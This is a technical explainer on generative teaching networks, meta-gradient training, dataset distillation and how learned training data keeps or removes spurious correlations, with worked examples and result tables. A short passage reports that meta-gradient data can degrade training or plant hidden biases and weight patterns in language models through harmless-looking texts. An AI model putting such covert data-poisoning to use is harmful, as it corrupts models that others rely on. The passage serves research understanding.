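Each term, read from right to left, shows how the images in one batch changed the learner's weights, how that change carried through the remaining steps, and how it affected the loss on real images. The same calculation also adjusts the learners' learning rate and momentum.

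Storing every intermediate result of 32 training steps would take a lot of memory. Such and colleagues stored only the learner's weights after each step and recomputed the rest as needed. Computing a meta-gradient this way took about 2.5 times as long as computing ordinary gradients.

### Keeping the meta-gradient stable

The middle factor in the formula is a product of matrices, one for each remaining step. If every matrix stretched a change in the first batch by 20%, the change would grow about 340-fold over 32 steps. If every matrix shrank it by 20%, less than a thousandth would remain. Small differences in the settings can therefore make the meta-gradient explode or vanish.

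Such and colleagues found that training diverged unless they chose the settings well. They first mixed the meta-gradient with a second estimate, obtained by trying random changes to the weights, but training still diverged whenever they increased the number of inner steps. Weight normalization worked better. It writes each set of weights W as a length g and a direction V,

W = g · V / ‖V‖

and training changes g and V instead of W. They applied it to both the generator and the learners. In 20 tuning runs with it and 20 without, it gave lower losses and made the result depend much less on the settings.

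Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced the instability to the way networks usually train (*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, 2025). They found that the meta-gradients of standard training routines are often infinite and generally unhelpful, because a tiny change in the training setup can change the result abruptly. They measured this with a quantity called metasmoothness and modified the training routine until it was smooth enough. They also reduced the memory needed by saving a few points of the training run and replaying the stretches in between. For a run of 1,000 steps, their method can keep about 30 saved states instead of 1,000, but it has to compute the run about four times. It works for models with billions of weights.

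### Learning the order of the images

Such and colleagues also let the generator control the order in which the learner sees the images. Instead of drawing new random numbers for each image, they fixed 4,096 sets of input numbers and adjusted these by meta-gradient along with the generator's weights. They compared four versions:

- new random inputs every time
- learned inputs in random order
- learned inputs in fixed batches, with the batches in random order
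- learned inputs in fixed batches and a fixed order

The version with everything fixed trained the best learners, and the one with new random inputs trained the worst. A fixed order lets the generator match each batch to the learner's state at that point in training. Such and colleagues used the fully fixed version in their later image experiments.

### Why each learner is different

If every learner had the same architecture and starting weights, the generator could produce images that improve those particular weights but teach other networks badly. The MNIST experiments therefore applied the idea of domain randomization to the learner instead of the image, by giving each new learner between 32 and 128 filters in its first layer and between 64 and 256 in each of the next two.

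How well such data transfers to other networks depends on what varied while it was being learned. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, Wilhelm and Ventura (2025) learned small datasets that teach a network to balance a pole on a cart in one training step. They used one architecture and varied only the random starting weights. The data also worked for networks of other sizes, but it was more sensitive to a change in the rule for drawing the starting weights.

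### Faster learning, but only at first

A company article by Clune, Rawal and colleagues (2019), also titled *Generative Teaching Networks*, reports that learners reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST after 32 steps, which took about half a second. They trained on 4,096 generated images, less than a tenth of the size of the real training set. Learners that took 32 steps on real digits did significantly worse, although Such and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and momentum by meta-gradient for them too.

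They also did better than with dataset distillation, which replaces a large dataset with a few learned synthetic images that train a network nearly as well. Dataset distillation adjusts the pixels of each image separately, whereas a generator can reuse what it has learned about the shape of a 3 in every 3 it makes. Such and colleagues found it hard to scale up the separate images without this sharing. In preliminary tests, however, Wilhelm and Ventura got better results from directly learned data than from a generator. They needed only one small batch for each task, so there was less for a generator to share.

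CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Learners there took 128 steps, and reached a given accuracy about four times faster on generated images than on real ones. Accuracy was measured on the real training images, which the generator had trained to do well on, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the generator's advantage.

With enough training, learners do better on real data than on generated images. Such and colleagues trained a generator with learners that took 16 steps, then trained new learners for longer on newly generated images. The new learners' accuracy kept rising, so the images were useful beyond 16 steps. But learners on real data gained more from the extra steps and overtook them, because the real set contains more distinct information, which takes longer to learn.

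### Searching for network designs

Fast learning is useful when training thousands of networks, as in architecture search, which tries many network designs to find a good one. Most of the computation goes into training each candidate long enough to judge it.

Such and colleagues generated 800 random network designs for CIFAR-10 and trained each for 128 steps on generated images. The resulting scores only have to put the designs in roughly the right order. Among the better half of the designs, the rank correlation with scores after long training on real data was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order. Training on real images took about 1,200 steps, roughly nine times as many, to predict the order equally well. Over all 800 designs, the correlation after training on generated images was 0.36.

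They then trained the best design fully on real images. The table compares it with the best design from a random search that judged candidates on real images. Cutout, a form of data augmentation, blanks out part of each picture.

| Data for judging the candidates | Search time on one graphics processor | Error | Error with Cutout | Error with Cutout, wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 10 days | 3.88% | 3.02% | 2.51% |
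| Generated images | 0.67 days | 3.84% | 2.92% | 2.42% |

Searching with generated data can be 15 times faster, even counting the eight hours needed to train the generator, and find a design about as good. The evidence doesn't show that it finds better designs, because the errors differ by only 4 to 10 of the 10,000 test images and each search ran only once. Another fast method, which shares weights between candidates, took a quarter of a day and reached an error of 3.92%.

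### Why most of the images look like nothing

Most of the generated digits are unrecognizable. In the fixed sequence of 32 batches, clear digits appear only in the last two, and the learners are already above 98% accuracy before they reach them. A network can therefore learn to recognize handwritten digits from images in which a person sees none. The generated CIFAR-10 images are unrecognizable throughout.

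In an appendix, Such and colleagues sort the possible explanations into three groups:

- **Realistic images would teach better, but the generator can't learn to make them.** The meta-gradient for an early batch has to pass through many training steps and may arrive distorted. This fits the fact that the clear digits come last, where it passes through the fewest steps. If it is right, generators should produce more realistic images as the training methods improve.
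- **Unrealistic images teach better.** One image might combine several styles of 7, or a 7 in several positions, so that the learner gets more from each step. Unrealistic images could also vary in ways that real ones don't, for example by showing 7s on many artificial backgrounds. Such and colleagues compare this to domain randomization and cite Tobin and colleagues and the robot hand.
- **Realism makes no difference.** Far more unrealistic images than realistic ones may be effective, so the generator usually ends up with unrealistic ones. Some might show only part of a digit, with the top half of a 7 in one image and the bottom half in another. This group doesn't explain why the last batches look like digits.

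Such and colleagues tested these ideas by averaging all the generated images of each digit, pixel by pixel, and the averages were recognizable. Domain randomization would produce this result, because random backgrounds cancel out in the average while the digit remains. But images that each contain half a 7 also average to a whole 7, and so do images that combine many styles of 7. Failed attempts at realistic digits could also have recognizable averages. Since all three groups of ideas would lead to this result, they conclude that the test can't decide between them.

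They suspected that the unrecognizable images were borderline cases, which help a learner separate one digit from another. In a second test, they trained a network on real digits and counted how often its answer for each generated image changed during training. The answer changed only twice on average for recognizable images, as expected for typical examples. But it also changed rarely for many unrecognizable images, which the borderline explanation doesn't predict.

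*What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) reports that networks trained on real images classify distilled images with high accuracy. The distilled images, though strange, therefore contain patterns that also occur in real ones, not just arbitrary signals that move the weights to good values. But adding real images to the distilled ones during training brought little benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy, so the two kinds of data affect training differently.

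### What the outer data rewards

Such et al. don't work out whether their objective would favor domain randomization. The cow and camel classifier from the beginning is simple enough to check by hand, and the calculation below is not from their paper. The classifier computes u·s + v·b from a shape cue s and a background cue b, and the background cue has a correlation of 0.9 with the label.

Let the generator make a single image with the label "cow", a shape cue of p and a background cue of q. The learner starts with u = 0 and v = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. This sets u to p and v to q, so the generator controls the weights directly. The outer loss on the real photographs is then

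L = 1 − 2u − 1.8v + 2u² + 1.8uv + v²

Suppose the generator starts with a typical cow on grass, p = 1 and q = 1, which gives a loss of 2.0. The derivatives of L with respect to p and q, which make up the meta-gradient, are 3.8 and 2.0. Subtracting 0.2 times the meta-gradient gives p = 0.24 and q = 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.17. Further steps bring the generator to p = 0.16 and q = 0.76, the weights that the classifier learned from the original photographs.

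If the outer photographs are instead balanced, so that half the cows and half the camels stand on sand, the 1.8 terms disappear and the generator settles at p = 0.5 and q = 0.

| Outer photographs | Shape cue of the generated image | Background cue | Outer loss | Accuracy, original link | Accuracy, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background has a 0.9 correlation with the label | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 95% | 50% |
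| Balanced | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 84% | 84% |

With the original photographs, removing the background cue would raise the generator's outer loss from 0.16 to 0.50, so the meta-gradient pushes the generator to put the cue back. If the correlation in the outer photographs is c, the best weight on the background is c/(2 − c²), which is zero only when c is zero. Like the search for simulator settings, the generator keeps whatever lowers the loss on the real photographs, including a spurious correlation.

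Both generated images are also unrealistic, since a real background in this example is either grass (+1) or sand (−1), never 0.76 or 0. The first image is unrealistic because it combines the averages of a whole dataset in one example, and a network trained on it still learns the spurious correlation. Unrealistic images are therefore not a sign that a generator has learned to randomize.

The generator's task is more like domain randomization when the learner's starting weights are random. If the learner starts with some weight on the background, a neutral background of 0 leaves that weight unchanged. A batch that shows grass or sand at random, unrelated to the label or the shape, removes it in one step. Balanced outer data therefore favor a generator that randomizes the background. With the original photographs as outer data, the batch that gives the lowest loss from any starting weights also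 varies the background, but the background matches the label in 88% of its images, so the learner still relies on it.

The averaged images could help tell these cases apart. Averaging the cows in the second kind of batch would give a mostly grass background. MNIST had no such link, because every real digit has the same black background.

Such and colleagues argue, more narrowly, that a learner shown only a few realistic images may pick up correlations that exist by chance. If two cows and two camels are each placed at random on one of two backgrounds, for example, the background separates the animals perfectly in one case out of eight. The outer loss is computed on tens of thousands of images, where these chance correlations nearly vanish, so the generator lowers that loss by preventing the learner from relying on them. This argument is sound, but it covers only correlations that come from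 having few examples, not ones that run through the whole real dataset, such as cows on grass.

The outer loss also doesn't reward a learner for handling backgrounds that the real data lacks, so the MNIST generator would have scored the same whether or not its learners could recognize a digit on a colored background. Such and colleagues never changed the background at test time, so their experiments don't show whether the strange images made learners robust to new backgrounds. Zakharov and colleagues tested DeceptionNet on digits pasted over color photographs, and those images would have been a suitable test here.

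Research on dataset distillation has since taken up the wider problem. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes that test data resemble the training data. It proposes using real images from several settings and reinforcing only what is common across the settings. This is easier than assembling balanced data, but someone still has to collect images in which the irrelevant features differ. A developer who already has a large balanced dataset could train on it directly, and a generator would mainly save training time.

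### Generators that write text

A generator can't adjust text as smoothly as pixels, because there is nothing between one word and the next. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, get around this with reinforcement learning. They call the method Dataset Policy Gradient:

1. A language model, the generator, writes a large set of texts.
2. A second language model, the target, trains on them. Each text's loss has a weight, which is set to 1.
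3. A formula chosen by the researchers measures some property of the trained target.
4. The meta-gradient shows how much the measure would improve if the weight of each text were slightly higher.
5. That number becomes the reward for the text, and the generator learns to write more texts like those with high rewards.

Without the fourth step, the researchers would have only one score for a whole training run, and would need perhaps thousands of times as much computing to find out which texts had helped. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, rewarding single texts leads to nearly the same update as scoring whole datasets.

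The researchers chose odd targets to see how precisely data can steer a model. The generator was a version of Llama 3.2 instructed only to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paraphrases and measured how closely the changes in a 21 × 21 patch of its output weights matched a QR code. Each round used 98,304 paraphrases and 96 training steps. After 200 rounds, training GPT-2 on the generator's texts produced a pattern in its weights that a phone could scan.

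A smaller version of the experiment drew the number 67 in 42 weights. The texts still looked like ordinary, if clumsy, paraphrases, with no hint of a number. When the goal was to shrink the output weights as a whole, the texts turned into strings of unrelated words.

Other targets changed the text in ways that a person can understand. When the measure was how well the target model predicted Spanish stories, the generator began to write its paraphrases as stories, and then in Spanish, although its instructions and the articles were in English. When the target was a random 32-character code, the generator learned to write out the code, which it had never seen.

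For the languages, Thrush and colleagues then trained a Llama model on 10 million tokens (word pieces) from each source and tested it on other stories. The table shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Adam and plain gradient descent are the methods used to train the target model while the generator was learning.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
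|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 |
| Paraphrases from the original generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 |
| Generator trained with plain gradient descent | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 |
| Generator trained with Adam | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| Stories in the target language | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

Stories in the target language were still the best training data, just as real images were best for a learner that had enough time to train. The generator had trained with a target model that took only one step, but its texts kept working over this much longer run. The texts also helped a version of Llama that the generator had not trained with.

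The generator trained with plain gradient descent never learned to write in the right language, but training on its texts lowered a model's perplexity on Spanish from 204 to 54. This is the closest parallel to the unrecognizable digits, because the model learned something useful from data that doesn't appear to contain it. A developer therefore can't tell what a model will learn from a dataset by reading it, and has to test the trained model.

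In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (Kaya and Rui, 2026), a model given a mathematics problem writes related problems with solutions, trains briefly on them and then attempts the original. Meta-gradients reward the practice problems that help. On 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 59.0%, compared with 49.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Without meta-gradient training, the model reached only 46.6% when it practiced on its own problems and fell to 41.2% when it practiced on problems from a standard training set. Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and learns how much weight to give each text. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for synthetic conversations, choosing the weights that give the lowest loss on real ones.

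The same control can do harm. Engstrom and colleagues used meta-gradients to alter training data so that networks would learn badly, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their method to plant a particular bias with texts that look harmless. None of these experiments tried to make a model ignore an irrelevant feature. A developer could set that as the target for Dataset Policy Gradient, for example by using the loss on balanced data, but would have to know which feature to balance.

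## Whether learned training data keeps spurious correlations

A generator that keeps whatever lowers the loss on real data should also reproduce that data's spurious correlations in its images. Several studies have tested whether this happens in dataset distillation, which learns a small set of images without a generator.

### Three ways to learn a few images

The learned images often start as pure noise. The most direct way to adjust their pixels is with a meta-gradient, as in a GTN. Because this takes a lot of computing, most methods match a simpler signal instead:

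- Gradient matching computes the gradient of the loss on real images and on learned ones and makes the two similar, so that one training step does about the same with either set.
- Feature matching passes both sets through a network, averages the features of each class, and minimizes the squared distance between the real average and the learned average.
- Trajectory matching, the method of *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), first trains networks on the real data and records their weights along the way. A new network then starts from recorded weights θ*ₜ and takes a few steps on the learned images, which brings it to weights θ̂. The recorded network took M steps on real data from the same point. The loss is ‖θ̂ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θ*ₜ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖².

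All three methods take their target from the real data, as a GTN does, and have no other information about which features are irrelevant. To that extent, the results below should carry over to a generator. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* also found that networks trained on distilled images made predictions like those of networks trained on real data but stopped early. The matching stopping point was 35 steps for gradient matching, 40 for feature matching, 90 for trajectory matching and 130 for the GTN objective applied directly to pixels.

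Two differences could help a generator. It can produce thousands of images, which leaves more room for unusual cases. Its outer loss also measures mistakes on real images, so a learner that relies on color is penalized for every digit in an unusual color, whereas such digits barely affect an average.

### Colored digits, backgrounds and damaged photographs

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, distilled three datasets in which 95% of each class shares an irrelevant feature. In the first, most zeros are red and most fours are green. The second shows clothes on photographed backgrounds, with most T-shirts in a bamboo forest and most trousers in a living room. The third is a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of each class have the same kind of damage, such as noise or blur. They trained new networks on the distilled images, tested them on images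 in which the feature had no link to the class, and compared the scores with those from data that never had the link.

On the colored digits, the correlation between color and digit lowered accuracy by about 4 points with ordinary training on the full dataset. With 10 distilled images per class, it lowered accuracy by more than 50 points for all three distillation methods. Backgrounds had a similar effect. On the damaged photographs, the spurious correlation harmed networks trained on distilled images less than those trained on the full data.

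The table gives accuracy with 50 images per class. The last two rows use a remedy explained below.

| Training images | Colored digits | Clothes on backgrounds | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images chosen at random | 27.2% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Feature matching | 23.8% | 44.6% | 38.7% |
| Trajectory matching | 33.9% | 62.3% | 39.5% |
| Gradient matching | 68.5% | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| Feature matching, reweighted | 91.5% | 65.0% | 40.2% |
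| Gradient matching, reweighted | 94.0% | 71.2% | 36.6% |

On the colored digits, real images chosen at random did about as badly as images distilled by feature matching. Much of the loss therefore comes from having so few images, and distillation doesn't prevent it. A small set is still enough to teach the shapes of digits, since feature matching reached 97.2% with the same number of images when the colors had no link to the digits.

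Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, independently studied the same question and varied the strength of the spurious correlation. The table shows accuracy on their colored digits, again with 50 images per class. "Augmented" means the method also applied random crops, flips and color shifts to the images.

| Share of digits in their usual color | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
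|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 95.2% | 8.9% |
| Gradient matching, augmented | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 1.4% |
| Gradient matching | 97.3% | 93.8% | 86.9% | 65.1% | 0.2% |
| Feature matching | 97.4% | 94.0% | 74.2% | 12.9% | 6.5% |

Both studies found that the full dataset loses about 4 points at 95% and that feature matching loses far more. Their results differ for the augmented form of gradient matching, which scored 84.3% for Lu and colleagues and 68.5% for Cui and colleagues. Lu and colleagues got the higher score even though their test seems to have been harder. With random test colors, a network that relies on color would score about 10%, so a score of 0.2% suggests that hardly any digit in their test had its usual color. Cui and colleagues started every distilled image from noise, while Lu and colleagues kept the methods' default settings,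 which may explain part of the difference.

Lu and colleagues also saw the reversal on damaged photographs. When 95% of the images followed the rule, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 37.3% after training on the full dataset, and from 52.3% to 38.2% with feature matching. At 100%, the distilled images gave 36.7% accuracy, against 24.6% for the full dataset.

### Why distillation amplifies some links

Cui and colleagues suggest that with only 10 images per class, all the chosen images may follow the color rule. For a single digit, the chance of this is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). With 50 images per class, the chance falls to 8%, but feature matching still scored only 23.8%. Their distilled images also started as noise, so the method did not choose real images.

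*FairDD* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of the starting images on pictures of clothes in which 90% of each class had the same background color. Feature matching started from real images with either the original mix of colors or an equal number of each. Accuracy was 36% with the original mix and 31% with the balanced one, so the matching objective evidently restored the link between class and color even when the starting images were balanced.

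The second explanation is that distillation concentrates on color because color is easy to learn. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and one study found that distilled images teach what a network learns early in training. This support is indirect, since the study did not use colored digits.

A third explanation, which Cui and colleagues give for feature matching, is that images following the rule dominate the average. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, write the target as a weighted sum. If πₐ is the share of a class that belongs to group a, such as the red zeros, and Φₐ is the average feature of that group, then

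target for the class = Σₐ πₐ · Φₐ

Suppose a feature is 1 for a red digit and 0 for any other color. If 95% of the zeros are red, the target average for zeros is 0.95, and ten reddish zeros can match it even if none of them is green. If the ten colors had equal weight for each digit, the target would be 0.1 for every digit, and redness would no longer distinguish them.

Weighting the groups equally recovers most of the lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared the learned images with each color group separately and gave each group the same weight. Accuracy on the clothes rose to about 79%, roughly what training on the full dataset achieved. Moslemi and colleagues instead averaged the groups equally to form a balanced target for matching. On digits with colored backgrounds, accuracy with 50 images per class rose from 48.8% to 96.8%, compared with 97.7% for the full dataset. Ordinary feature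 matching gave each digit a nearly uniform background, while the balanced target produced varied backgrounds behind clear digits. These images look domain-randomized, but their variety came from the balanced target, not from feature matching itself.

This third explanation also suggests why gradient matching loses less. Once a network classifies by color, a green zero produces a large error and therefore a large gradient, which gives it more influence than it has in feature matching, where every image counts equally. A green zero also has extra influence on a GTN's meta-gradient, so a GTN might behave more like gradient matching on colored digits.

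For the damaged photographs, Cui and colleagues assume that distillation blends many images, so noise cancels out and blur adds little to images that are already blurred. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues still saw the reversal with damage such as fog, altered brightness and stronger color saturation, which doesn't cancel when images are blended. The distilled images also have less to lose because they start from a lower score, but that wouldn't make them better than the full dataset at 100%. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open.

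Distillation can amplify a spurious correlation even when it is weak. Moslemi and colleagues made some CIFAR-10 pictures gray and left others in color, with 60% of each class in that class's more common form. The largest accuracy gap between gray and color pictures of the same class was 14 points after training on the full dataset and 27 to 35 points after training on data distilled by three methods.

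### Giving rare images more weight

Zhou, Moslemi and their colleagues needed a label for each image's color group. Cui and colleagues' remedy finds the rare images without such labels:

1. Train a separate network whose descriptions place images with the same easily learned feature, such as color, close together.
2. Estimate how crowded the surroundings of each image are. If Φ(x) is the description of image x, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero, the density is f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K(‖Φ(x) − Φ(xᵢ)‖).
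3. Weight each image by the inverse, 1/f(x), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Use the weighted averages as the target for feature or gradient matching.

Suppose 95 zeros form one tight red cluster and 5 form a green one. The densities are proportional to 95 and 5, so each red zero gets a weight proportional to 1/95 and each green one 1/5. Both clusters then have the same total weight. (The published version scales the weights somewhat differently, but follows the same idea.)

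With 5% exceptions and 50 images per class, reweighting raised the accuracy of feature matching from 23.8% to 91.5% on the colored digits. Cui and colleagues also tried distilling without weights and then training the final network with SelecMix, a debiasing method that blends images whose class and color disagree. This reached only 53.7%. The distilled digits in their example included none in an unusual color, so SelecMix had no exceptions to blend. Debiasing the real data before distilling worked better, but not as well as reweighting (65.6% against 86.5%, with 10 images per class).

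The method depends on having enough images that break the spurious correlation. Accuracy was 75.4% when these exceptions made up 1% of the images (about 490), and 49.0% when they made up 0.5%. On photographs of faces, where the label was age and 99.5% of the images followed a link between age and gender, the gain was under 2 points with 50 images per class. When there was no such link, the weighting lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points in tests on ordinary images of digits and clothes and on CIFAR-10.

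Density also only suggests which images matter, because mislabeled or badly drawn digits are rare too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) found that scores commonly used to select informative training images largely follow the spurious feature and do not capture how difficult the relevant features are. Its method scores the two kinds of feature separately. A developer should look at a score's highest-ranked images before relying on it.

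### Pretrained vision models

Many developers now take a large pretrained vision model, keep its weights fixed and train only a linear classifier on its features. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) adapted gradient matching to this setup and learned one image per class for each of four models (CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3).

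Two of the datasets have misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds, described earlier, contains waterbirds and landbirds. Spawrious contains four dog breeds, each with its own surroundings in training, such as bulldogs in forests and corgis in deserts. The test set changes these pairings, with bulldogs on mountains and corgis in forests.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, repeated these tests with an objective much closer to a GTN's. Because only a linear classifier is trained, a formula can replace the inner training run:

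W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

Here X holds the features of the learned images, Y holds their labels, and λ is a small constant. The outer loss measures how well the classifier W does on real images, and training uses its gradient to update the learned images.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models, and separately for the best and worst of them on Spawrious.

| Training images | Waterbirds | Spawrious | Spawrious, DINO-v2 | Spawrious, MoCo-v3 |
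|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 86.5% | 53.6% | 78.1% | 35.8% |
| One learned image per class, Cazenavette and colleagues | 79.0% | 48.3% | 80.8% | 32.7% |
| One learned image per class, Peng and colleagues | 78.3% | 47.9% | 78.3% | 33.2% |
| One real image per class, the closest to the class average | 65.5% | 48.4% | 80.2% | 30.5% |

On ordinary photographs, the learned images of Cazenavette and colleagues beat single real images (87.2% against 80.6% on 100 classes of ImageNet). On Spawrious that advantage disappears. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that the learned images may have picked up the pretrained models' reliance on backgrounds. In support of this, the images made with DINO-v2 show recognizable dogs, while those made with MoCo-v3 show almost only the surroundings. The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the choice between learned and real images.

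The 79.0% average on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the classifiers learned to tell the birds apart, because 4,510 of the 5,794 birds in the standard test set are landbirds, and a classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8%. Classifiers trained on the learned images scored 77.8% with MoCo-v3, 77.9% with CLIP and 78.0% with EVA-02. Only DINO-v2 was clearly higher, at 82.1%, compared with 95.5% when trained on the full dataset. Accuracy on each combination of bird and background would show whether the classifiers used the background.

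Peng and colleagues' similar results suggest that scoring the classifier on real images does not by itself remove a spurious correlation. Their batches of real images were balanced by class but not by background. Also, a single learned image per class could not show the same dog in several places, whereas a generator could.

### What the outer data must contain

The real data used to evaluate learned images must show each irrelevant feature with every label, in roughly equal proportions. If some combinations are rare, they need as much total weight as the common ones.

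If the developer knows the feature and can label it, weighting the groups equally is the simplest method and gives the best results. If the feature is unknown, density reweighting is worth trying, provided the data has at least several hundred exceptions. If there are no exceptions, weighting can't help, as the collapse at 100% in Lu and colleagues' table shows. The developer then has to create exceptions by randomizing the outer data with a simulator or replacing the backgrounds of photographs.

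Any correction for a spurious correlation should come before or while the images are learned, because the finished set may no longer contain exceptions to the correlation. For a generative teaching network (GTN), this means sampling balanced outer batches.

### A direct test of the generator's conjecture

The distillation results concern features that vary in the real data. Such and colleagues' conjecture also covers features that the real data holds constant, such as the black background of their digits. A direct test could go as follows:

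1. Train a generator on ordinary MNIST digits and train learners on its images.
2. Train other learners of the same design on real digits until they are equally accurate on ordinary test digits.
3. Test both groups on digits pasted over patches of grayscale photographs.
4. Repeat the first and third steps after painting the outer border of every generated image black, as it nearly always is in real digits.

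If the conjecture is right, learners taught by the generator should do better on the photographic backgrounds, and painting the borders black should remove at least part of that advantage. A third group trained on real digits with random backgrounds would show how much ordinary domain randomization achieves. A small classifier trained to guess the label from the border alone would help distinguish randomization, where the borders vary without revealing the label, from a new spurious correlation, where they reveal it.

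The same setup can measure how much a generator keeps an existing link between color and digit. One generator would get outer data in which 95% of the digits follow a color rule, and another would get digits in random colors. Comparing their learners on randomly colored test digits would show whether the outer loss protects a generator from the color rule better than the matching objectives protect distilled images. Each generator would need several training runs, since a single run could produce unusual images by chance.

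## Testing whether a network still relies on an irrelevant feature

After randomizing a feature, a developer has to check that the network ignores it. Accuracy on images like the training images can't show this, since the cow classifier that relied on the background scored higher on such images than the one that ignored it.

Lower accuracy in a new setting doesn't show whether a network relies on a particular irrelevant feature, because several features usually change at once, as they did between the camera traps that Beery and colleagues studied.

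### Comparing predictions in pairs

A better test changes one feature and holds the rest fixed:

1. Pick one feature and a set of test images with known answers.
2. Make a copy of each image in which only that feature differs. A simulator can render the same scene again with a new texture. With photographs, edit the picture or photograph the same object twice.
3. Run the network on both versions and count the pairs it gets right both times, wrong both times, right only before the change, and right only after it.
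4. Repeat with values farther and farther outside the training range, and note where the answers start to change.
5. Do the same for the next feature. (LIBERO-Plus, which tests robot policies, sorts its tasks by the kind of change in a similar way.)

If a feature is irrelevant, two versions of an image that differ only in that feature have the same correct answer, so a changed answer is a sign that the network relies on the feature. For a network that outputs a position, the distance between its two outputs can be used in the same way.

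The cow classifier computes u·s + v·b, so swapping grass for sand changes its answer whenever the shape term u·s is smaller in size than v. The last column of the table follows from this condition.

| Training images with a redrawn background | Accuracy on images like the original ones | Answers that change when the background is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Half | 93% | 27% |
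| All | 84% | 0% |

The first two classifiers look almost equally good in the middle column, but one nearly always follows the background and the other follows it about a quarter of the time.

Testing each image with and without a change to the irrelevant feature also makes a small test more sensitive. Suppose a network gets 170 of 200 images right in both versions, 14 right only before the change, 4 right only after it, and 12 wrong both times. Its accuracy falls from 92% to 87%. If the change had no effect, the 18 images it gets right in only one version would split evenly on average, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. With two separate sets of 200 images, a difference in accuracy at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

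The fourth step detects reliance that shows mainly outside the randomization range. For example, the classifier trained on 1,000 fully randomized images kept a tiny weight on the background. Swapping a background of +1 for −1 changes about 2% of its answers, but swapping +40 for −40 would change roughly three quarters of them.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test of this kind from real photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. ImageNet supplies hand-drawn boxes around many objects, and an algorithm called GrabCut traced each object's outline inside its box. They could then put the same object on different backgrounds:

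- **Same class:** the background comes from another picture of the same class.
- **Random class:** the background comes from a picture of any class.
- **Background only:** a tiled strip of the surroundings covers the whole box, so the object is gone.

They also looked through the test pictures by hand and removed bad cutouts.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy comes from the size of the covered box, which is a clue to the size of the object. A network trained on cutouts against black, without any backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

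The background gap, which is accuracy on same-class backgrounds minus accuracy on random ones, measures how much a network relies on the background. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the damage from cutting and pasting largely cancels. The table shows results for ResNet-50. The first two networks trained on about 45,000 pictures each, and the third on about four times as many.

| Training images | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap | Background only |
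|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points | 40.5% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 points | 14.6% |
| Original photographs, larger set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

Training on random backgrounds closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original photographs by about 13 points, probably in part because the network trained only on pasted pictures, which look different from photographs. The network trained on the larger ordinary set still relied on the background, but it was more accurate than the randomized one even on random backgrounds (75.6% against 71.5%). A network with no gap is therefore not necessarily the best choice for unfamiliar backgrounds, and a developer should look at accuracy as well. Training on random backgrounds with the larger set might have given both a small gap and high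 accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues didn't try it.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points. A particular background can mislead a network more than the average gap indicates. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network trained on the nine classes name the background's class instead of the object's.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, compared 32 networks and found that the background-only test and the swap test can disagree about which networks rely more on the background. With the object painted white, ResNet-18 recognized 0.9% of the pictures, and a much larger network trained on far more images recognized 5.9%. But the stronger networks lost less accuracy when a white or textured background replaced the real one. A network that can use the background when the object is hidden may still rely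 on the object when it is visible. The background-only score is therefore a poor measure of reliance, and a developer should use the swap test.

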